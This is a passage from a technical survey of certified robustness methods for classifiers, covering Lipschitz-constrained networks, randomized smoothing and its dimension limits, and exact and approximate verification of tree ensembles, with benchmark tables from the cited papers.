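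The motivation for this design is a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the input and possibly flips its sign. In one dimension, the restriction arises because a length-preserving kernel (a, b, c) must be perpendicular to shifted copies of itself. On a ring of five or more pixels, a shift by two gives ac = 0 and a shift by one gives ab + bc = 0, so only one entry can be non-zero.

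As stated, the theorem fails when the kernel spans the whole image, so it needs an extra condition. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it uses an inequality as an equality. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, which only require that shifts preserve length. The theorem also doesn't rule out orthogonal convolutions that mix several channels, such as SOC.

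### Accuracy and scale

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as Hu and colleagues report them. BRONet, from 2025, builds its orthogonal layers from reflections.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
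| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

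At similar size, LipNeXt scores less than a point higher than BRONet at the smallest radius and about three points higher at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger without more data improved its score at 36/255 but lowered it at the other two radii, a sign of overfitting. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model helped more than changing the architecture, raising BRONet's score by almost eight points at 36/255.

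On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet is a residual network from 2023.

| Network | Parameters | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
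| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest gain is at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies eight points more than LiResNet and has more than twice its clean accuracy. LipNeXt also has about 40 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its design and how much from its size. At radius 36/255, BRONet comes within half a point of the two-billion-parameter network while using a twenty-third as many parameters, though its training data included generated images.

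LipNeXt makes large networks practical. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the one-billion-parameter network takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. The accuracy gains from size are modest, however. Doubling to two billion parameters added about one point of certified accuracy at either radius. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, wider layers kept helping, but going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. Clean accuracy also remains low compared with ordinary networks, which exceed 80% on ImageNet with far fewer parameters.

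### Other distances and transformers

Nearly all these results are for ℓ2 distance, and they convert poorly to ℓ∞. To cover every change of up to 2/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 2/255 × √3072, or about 111/255. Even the largest LipNeXt certifies less than 56% of images at that radius, while certified training for ℓ∞ reaches about 65% at 2/255 without training on generated images. SortNet is an exception because it was designed for ℓ∞, and it certifies 40.4% of images at 8/255.

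A transformer's standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For example, if the tokens are three numbers, q, a and −a, and all the weights are 1, then near q = 0 the output for the first token changes (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as q, which is 67 times for a = 10 and 6,667 times for a = 100. A finite constant exists on any bounded set of inputs, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses this to construct 1-Lipschitz attention layers whose settings depend on the range of inputs. Another approach replaces the products in attention with squared distances, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. *CertViT* (2023) applied distance-based attention to image classifiers and found that simply forcing the constant down left both clean and certified accuracy very low.

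In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict internet text. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a certificate. Much of the bound's size probably comes from multiplying worst cases, because no value inside the network exceeded 160 on a test batch of 393,000 tokens.

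### How far the certificate falls short

The Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast the score can change anywhere, so the certified radius at a particular input can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model decides by the sign of a single score and L = 1, so the certified radius is the absolute value of the score. If the score is x/2, the boundary is at x = 0, and the certified radius at x = 1 is 0.5, half the true distance.

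A signed distance classifier removes this slack. Its score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The certificate is therefore exact by definition, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that the function is 1-Lipschitz. Replacing x/2 with x in the example produces such a classifier without changing any decisions. More generally, *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and exact certificates. In principle, Lipschitz certificates need not reduce accuracy on classes that are far enough apart. The proof doesn't show how to train a network to approximate such a function.

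Attacks give a rough measure of how much robustness the certificates miss in trained networks. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists results for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. A CPL network with 64.4% certified accuracy classified 71.3% of images correctly under attack. For a newer version of LiResNet, the figures were 78.1% and 82.3%. For the 4% to 7% of images that withstood the attacks but were not certified, either the certificate was too small or the attacks missed an adversarial example.

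## What does averaging over random noise guarantee?

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it doesn't require the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. It takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Each class's share of the vote changes gradually as the input changes, even where the classifier's own prediction changes abruptly, so a small enough change to the input can't overturn a clear majority.

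### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, which returns one class for each input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c),

where η shifts every feature independently with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for g, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. If f returns the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then g returns the same class everywhere within the ℓ2 distance

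r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 0.73.

Most implementations replace pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, this lowers the radius to 0.64. The radius shrinks more when the votes are spread over many classes. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the simpler formula certifies nothing once pA is ½ or less. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.1, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.29.

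### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The theorem assumes nothing about f beyond these probabilities, so the proof looks for the worst classifier that fits them. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The worst f returns A on a set of points with total probability pA under the noise around x, and chooses points that become as unlikely as possible under the noise around x + δ. Moving the centre of the noise multiplies the density at a point z by

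exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns A for every point up to some flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and B beyond it.

Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so this boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the attack, the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. An attack of that length puts the centre of the noise exactly on the boundary, and the vote is tied. With more classes, the runner-up gets a flat boundary of its own, and the same calculation gives the full formula.

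Since the real f could be this worst case, no method can prove a larger ℓ2 radius from pA and pB alone. For a linear two-class classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. The result is equivalent to saying that, for every f, Φ⁻¹(pA) as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore gives a known Lipschitz constant without the special layers that Lipschitz networks need.

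### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, although this is possible for some simple tree models, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two stages. They run f on 100 noisy copies and note the leading class. Then they run it on many fresh copies, usually 100,000, count the votes for that class and compute a lower confidence limit on pA. If the limit is above ½, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise it abstains. The second stage uses fresh copies because a class that leads in a small sample usually looks more common than it is. If ten classes are equally likely, for example, the leader in 100 votes gets about 15 on average instead of 10.

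Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA is 1. If f returned the class with probability p, all n noisy copies would get that class with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to the permitted failure probability, 0.001, gives a lower limit on pA of 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
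| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

These are the largest radii the procedure can certify, however robust the model is. Certifying a radius of 2.5 takes 24 million copies, and a radius of 3 takes 7 billion. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to run 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, and at that speed 7 billion would take about three months. Extra copies help much less when the vote is not close to unanimous. If 90% of the copies agree, going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 raises the radius only from 0.61 to 0.63.

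*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times faster by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the model, which replaces much of the sampling.

The largest radius that can be certified grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies. Ordinary classifiers do badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

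### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A tiny change to the input may still fool the base classifier f, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys f alone has no guarantee.

f and g can also disagree on unaltered inputs. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that increasing the noise shrinks some decision regions until they disappear. Suppose an input has one feature, and f returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere. Once σ exceeds 1.48, even the noisy copies of an input at 0 fall outside the interval more than half the time, so g never returns A. With more features, this happens at a smaller σ. If A occupies a ball of radius 1 in a space of 3,072 features, it disappears from g once σ exceeds about 0.018.

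The failure probability covers only the chance that an unrepresentative sample puts the lower limit above the true pA. It applies to each certificate separately, so if 10,000 certificates each have a failure probability of 0.001, up to ten on average could rest on such a sample. It holds for inputs chosen by an attacker only if the attacker can't predict the noise, and it doesn't cover rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

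The system can't compute g exactly in use either, so it takes another vote, usually a smaller one, on each input. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, and returns a class other than g's with probability at most 0.001. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The certificate protects less against abstentions than against wrong answers, because an attacker who stays within the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain.

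### Removing the noise first

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining by placing a purpose-built denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced this denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such models generate images by removing noise in many steps, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. At step t, the model expects an image scaled by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. The smoothing procedure therefore looks for the step at which

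σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and asks the model for its estimate of the clean image. If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, the right step has α_t = 0.8.

The method uses this first estimate and skips the remaining steps. The estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the usual step-by-step process adds fresh noise and introduces false details that can change the class. A more advanced process without fresh noise raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64% with the single step to 73%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

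Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without any retraining, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 1 they certified 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for the largest Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues. Their classifier had an advantage because it was pretrained on extra images, and each certificate took 10,000 passes through both models. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, one A100 processor takes about two minutes per image, or two weeks for the whole test set.

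At radius 3 on ImageNet, the method certified only 13.1% of images, while the best noise-trained classifier reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is heavy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, attribute the problem to errors in the denoiser's noise estimate. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times this error, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. This mismatch, called covariate shift, tends to grow with σ.

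To fix this, they fine-tune the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the result. The table gives certified accuracy using the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
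| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, no retraining (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Denoising, ordinary fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% | 22% |
| Denoising, fine-tuning on worst cases (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 29% |

Only the last two rows use the same base models, so comparing them is the fairest test of the remedy. The remedy gains four to seven points in these columns. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the gains there amount to five to seven images. The CIFAR-10 evidence is somewhat stronger because they tested 500 images.

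### A different noise level for each input

A single σ has to suit every input. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.25 can't certify any radius above 0.8, while σ = 1 can certify radii up to 3.2 but makes many images unrecognizable. Choosing the best σ for each input instead can produce false certificates, because the radius at x assumes that nearby inputs get the same σ as x. The vote at a neighbour with a different σ may favour another class, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs such a counterexample.

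*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ can vary between images without invalidating the certificate, provided it is constant throughout each certified region. The method ensures this by treating the choice among 0.25, 0.5 and 1 as a classification problem and smoothing that classifier too. One vote selects σ and certifies a radius within which the selection can't change. A second vote uses that σ to classify the image and certifies a radius for that class. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities add up, so each vote is allowed half of the permitted 0.001. Sun, Mao and Vechev also formalised the proofs in the proof checker Lean.

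The table compares this method with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method. On ImageNet, the adaptive methods choose between only two noise levels, 0.5 and 1.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.25 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 0 |
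| Fixed, σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% | 56.0% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at most radii. At smaller radii, fixed noise with σ = 0.5 beats both, even though only the adaptive methods were fine-tuned. A user who cares about one radius is therefore often better off with the right fixed σ, but dual smoothing covers a wide range of radii with one system. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

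### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers on smoothing summarise their results as an average certified radius, counting each misclassified image as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this metric. The radius grows steeply as pA approaches 1, so easy images dominate the average. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another.

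Consider a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One model always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images with a unanimous vote. The other is right on every image with pA = 0.9. Their average radii depend on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | Model that always gives the same answer | Model that is right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
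| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

At the usual 100,000 copies, the useless model wins easily.

The same bias appears in real networks. On CIFAR-10, training methods that raised the average radius classified fewer images correctly than plain training on noise. Sun and colleagues exploited the measure by discarding hard images during training and putting more weight on easy ones, and achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10. Of the ten papers they examined that claimed the best results with customised models, seven relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend publishing the distribution of pA over the test images instead, from which readers can calculate certified accuracy for any radius and number of copies.

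### The dimension barrier

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, so its ℓ∞ guarantees need the same conversion as those of Lipschitz networks. With d features, an ℓ2 radius of r covers an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. The radius of 1.91 from the unanimous vote covers about 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 features, but only about 1.25/255 on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528.

Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to an ℓ∞ guarantee works well for small changes to small images. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model certifies 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers 2.3/255 in ℓ∞. The best certified training certifies about as many at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is about 80%, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned model, which used extra training data. Covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, no model in the dual smoothing comparison certified more than 9%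 of images, while SortNet certifies 40.4% at 8/255.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows why changing the kind of noise can't remove the factor of √d if the noise is independent for each feature. Suppose f depends only on the sum of all features. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every feature shifts the sum by εd, with no cancellation, and so outweighs the noise once ε exceeds about σ/√d. A certificate that must hold for every possible f has to allow for this one. Some noise is worse than Gaussian noise. For example, with uniform noise of standard deviation 0.5, no such certificate on CIFAR-10 can exceed an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15/255.

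*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that the noise needed to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius must grow with the dimension until it obscures the image. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

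The most general result, from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020), covers every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input, provided the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable. If a certificate uses only the class probabilities, its ℓ∞ radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. A method that uses more information about the classifier could avoid this limit, but the one Yang and colleagues discuss was 100 times slower. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still described conversion from ℓ2 as the best way to get ℓ∞ certificates from smoothing.

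The barrier matters less if higher resolution adds only redundant pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 16 identical ones, averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Real high-resolution images also contain fine detail that noise destroys, so the gain is smaller in practice.

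For Gaussian noise, the upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) stays near 5σ as the dimension d grows. The bound is 5/√d times the typical length of the noise, which grows in proportion to √d. The paper describes even the ℓ2 radius as shrinking with dimension because of the 5/√d factor, which is misleading for Gaussian noise.

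For ℓ1 distance, uniform noise works best. If each feature's noise is uniform between −λ and λ, the certified ℓ1 radius is 2λ(pA − ½). At an ℓ1 radius of 1, Yang and colleagues certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images this way, compared with 39% using the earlier Laplace noise.

For discrete data, the noise can randomly replace or delete features instead of shifting them, and the certificate then covers attacks that change up to a certain number of features. Deletion also works for files and text, where an attacker may insert or remove items as well as alter them.

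## How is a tree ensemble verified, and when does it become intractable?

Randomized smoothing works on tree ensembles, but it certifies a vote over the ensemble's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not the ensemble itself. The ensemble's score takes only finitely many values, so in principle a verifier could check them all. For a single tree, this takes one pass through the tree. For hundreds of trees, there can be far too many combinations of leaves to check, so verifiers must rule out most of them without checking them individually or compute only a bound on the score.

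### Why gradients don't help

The PGD attack fails on tree ensembles because it follows the slope of the model's error, and a tree's score is flat within each leaf and jumps at thresholds. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Lipschitz certificates fail too, because a function that jumps over an arbitrarily small distance has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Attackers can instead use methods that need only the model's decisions, but the changes these methods find can be much larger than necessary. Chen and colleagues ran one on a boosted model of 100 trees that detects web spam, with features scaled between 0 and 1. The attack's successful changes had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.027, about 35 times the average of 0.00076 for the smallest changes that would have worked.

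### One tree: measure the distance to each leaf

Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. The root's box contains every possible input, and each split cuts a box in two along one feature. A leaf's box is therefore defined by a lower and an upper limit on each feature. Every input inside the box reaches that leaf, and the boxes of a tree's leaves don't overlap.

Chen and colleagues use these boxes to verify a single tree exactly. For each leaf that gives a different class, the verifier computes how far each feature must move to enter the leaf's box. The largest of these moves is the ℓ∞ distance to the box. The smallest distance across these leaves is r*, the size of the smallest change that alters the decision.

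For example, suppose a tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 4. If so, it returns class 0 when x₂ ≤ 7 and class 1 otherwise. If not, it returns class 0 when x₂ ≤ 2 and class 1 otherwise. The input (3, 5) gets class 0. Raising x₂ alone by more than 2 changes the result to class 1, as does raising x₁ alone by more than 1. The decision is therefore safe for every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.

Computing every box takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Since each split changes the limits of only one feature, the verifier can instead update the distance as it moves down the tree, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone. The same boxes give exact answers for ℓ1 if the verifier adds up the moves, and for ℓ2 if it takes their Euclidean length.

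### Several trees: which leaves can occur together?

Adding a second tree creates a new difficulty. For example, with one feature x = 5 and ε = 1, x can range from 4 to 6. Tree A gives −1 if x is at most 4.5 and +2 otherwise. Tree B gives +2 if x is at most 5.5 and −1 otherwise. The decision is safe if the two trees' total stays positive over that range.

The worst leaf of each tree gives −1, so adding them gives a lower bound of −2, which proves nothing. But no input can reach both leaves, because x would have to be at most 4.5 and also above 5.5. The possible totals are:

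| Value of x | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.5 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Above 4.5, up to 5.5 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Above 5.5, up to 6 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The true minimum is +1, so the ensemble is robust. Interval bounds for neural networks err for the same reason, since they add up the worst cases of units that share an input.

Listing the possible totals becomes impractical with many trees and features. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof, like the one for ReLU networks, encodes a 3-SAT formula. Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables and counts a value above 0.5 as true. If the formula has 13 clauses, the leaf where the clause fails gives −13 and the others give +1. The total is 13 if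 every clause holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause fails. This construction is simpler than the one for ReLU networks, which needs extra units to penalise half-true values, because a tree's thresholds already sort every number into true or false.

This makes local robustness hard as well. The perturbation set is the same as in the proof for ReLU networks, the box in which every variable ranges over [0, 1]. Its centre corresponds to the assignment in which every variable is false. If that assignment does not satisfy the formula, the ensemble is robust on the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Each tree has only three levels, so the difficulty comes from many small trees sharing variables.

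### The mixed-integer encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a binary variable that is 1 if the test is true. In the example, let p₁ stand for x ≤ 4.5 and p₂ for x ≤ 5.5. Tree A then gives 2 − 3p₁ and tree B gives −1 + 3p₂, so the total is

1 − 3p₁ + 3p₂.

Setting p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 gives a total of −2, which no x can produce. Any x that is at most 4.5 is also at most 5.5, so the encoding adds the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂, and the minimum becomes +1. In general, each feature needs one chain of such constraints, ordered by increasing threshold.

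Deeper trees also need a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf, and these variables add up to 1 in each tree. At each split, the variables for leaves on the true side can add up to at most p, and those for leaves on the false side to at most 1 − p. Once the solver has fixed every p, exactly one leaf per tree gets the value 1. The leaf variables don't have to be binary, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

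The solver can minimise the score within a perturbation set, or it can find the closest input to the original that produces a wrong decision. The encoding handles ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. It can also include rules about valid inputs, for example that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is true.

Kantchelian and colleagues used it to compare classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 6. A boosted model of 1,000 trees and a forest of 80 trees had error rates of 0.25% or less, but were easier to fool than all five other kinds of classifier under every distance measure. The comparison may overstate the robustness of two of the five, a neural network and a support vector machine, because their figures came from attacks that may have missed smaller image changes that would also fool them.

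They then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million adversarial inputs with up to 28 changed pixels each. It resisted attacks on a few pixels better than any of the other models, but small changes to many pixels fooled it more easily than before. It was also much harder to verify. After a day on a six-core processor, the solver was still searching for the smallest change to a single image that would fool the model.

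### A graph of overlapping leaves

Chen and colleagues turned verification into a graph problem. Each leaf whose box meets the perturbation set becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible output of K trees then corresponds to a K-clique, a set of K nodes, one per tree, that are all joined to each other.

This works because a set of boxes has a point in common whenever every pair of them overlaps. On any one feature, each box is an interval. The interval with the highest lower limit overlaps each of the others, so all their upper limits lie above that lower limit, and the values just above it belong to every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box.

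Other shapes lack this property. Suppose the perturbation set is a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), one leaf requires x₁ > 0.8 and another requires x₂ > 0.8. Each leaf's box meets the disc and the two boxes overlap, but every point in the overlap is at least 1.13 from the centre, outside the disc. The graph method therefore applies directly to ℓ∞ sets and other boxes, while ℓ2 sets need an extra check. The method also relies on each split testing only one feature, as splits in ordinary tree ensembles do.

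For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues bound the time for an exact answer by

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree, so it is small when there are few trees. Two trees with 64 leaves each have only 4,096 combinations. The second term is small when there are few features. With 100 trees of 64 leaves, n^K is more than 10¹⁸⁰, but with two features (2Kn)^d is only about 164 million. The trees contain at most 6,300 thresholds, which cut the plane into at most about ten million rectangles, and the score is constant on each. With the 784 features of an MNIST image, both terms are too large to be useful.

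### Merging a few trees at a time

If an exact answer would take too long, the graph can still give a bound. The multi-level method of Chen and colleagues divides the trees into small groups and lists the combinations of leaves that can occur together within each group. It treats each combination as a single leaf, whose box is the overlap of the original boxes and whose value is the sum of the original values. Adding the lowest value from each group gives a lower bound on the score. In the two-tree example, merging A and B produces leaves with values 1, 4 and 1, so the bound is exact.

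The bound is sound because the verifier ignores only conflicts between groups, which can make the bound too low but never too high. The verifier can merge the groups into larger ones to remove more conflicts, and can stop after any level. Merging all the groups into one gives the exact answer but takes exponential time in the worst case. For models with more than two classes, the verifier compares the correct class with each other class in turn, reversing the signs of the other class's leaf values.

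On the 200-tree MNIST model, which was trained to be robust, the method proved 78% of test inputs robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per input, and the mixed-integer method took ten minutes. Both times include a ten-step search for the largest radius, so checking one fixed radius should be faster.

The table gives further results from Chen and colleagues. Its last column is the average radius that the multi-level method proved, as a share of the exact average radius.

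| Model | Features | Trees | Exact method | Multi-level method | Share of exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 80 | 6 min | 3.4 s | 79% |
| Higgs boson data | 28 | 300 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 784 | 200 | 6 min | 5.1 s | about 100% |
| MNIST, robust training | 784 | 200 | 10 min | 12.6 s | 96% |

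For the last four models, the exact figures come from 50 inputs and the other figures from 500, so those shares are approximate. The Higgs model took longest to solve exactly, though it has only 28 features. It has the most trees, and 28 features are already too many for the term (2Kn)^d to be useful.

Letting the binary variables take fractional values works well as a starting point for neural networks but helped little here. On the robust MNIST model, the relaxed program took almost as long to solve as the exact one and certified an average radius of 0.019, when the true value was 0.264.

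### Search and abstract interpretation

How much the multi-level bound improves depends on which trees are merged. If the example ensemble contains two copies of each tree (A, B, A, B), the true minimum is 2. Merging each A with a B gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is exact, but merging the two As together and the two Bs together gives −2 − 2 = −4, the same as no merging. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, point out that much of the merging is wasted in this way. They add that each level takes exponentially more computation than the last, so the method usually stalls after a few steps, and that it produces no concrete counterexample until all the trees have been merged.

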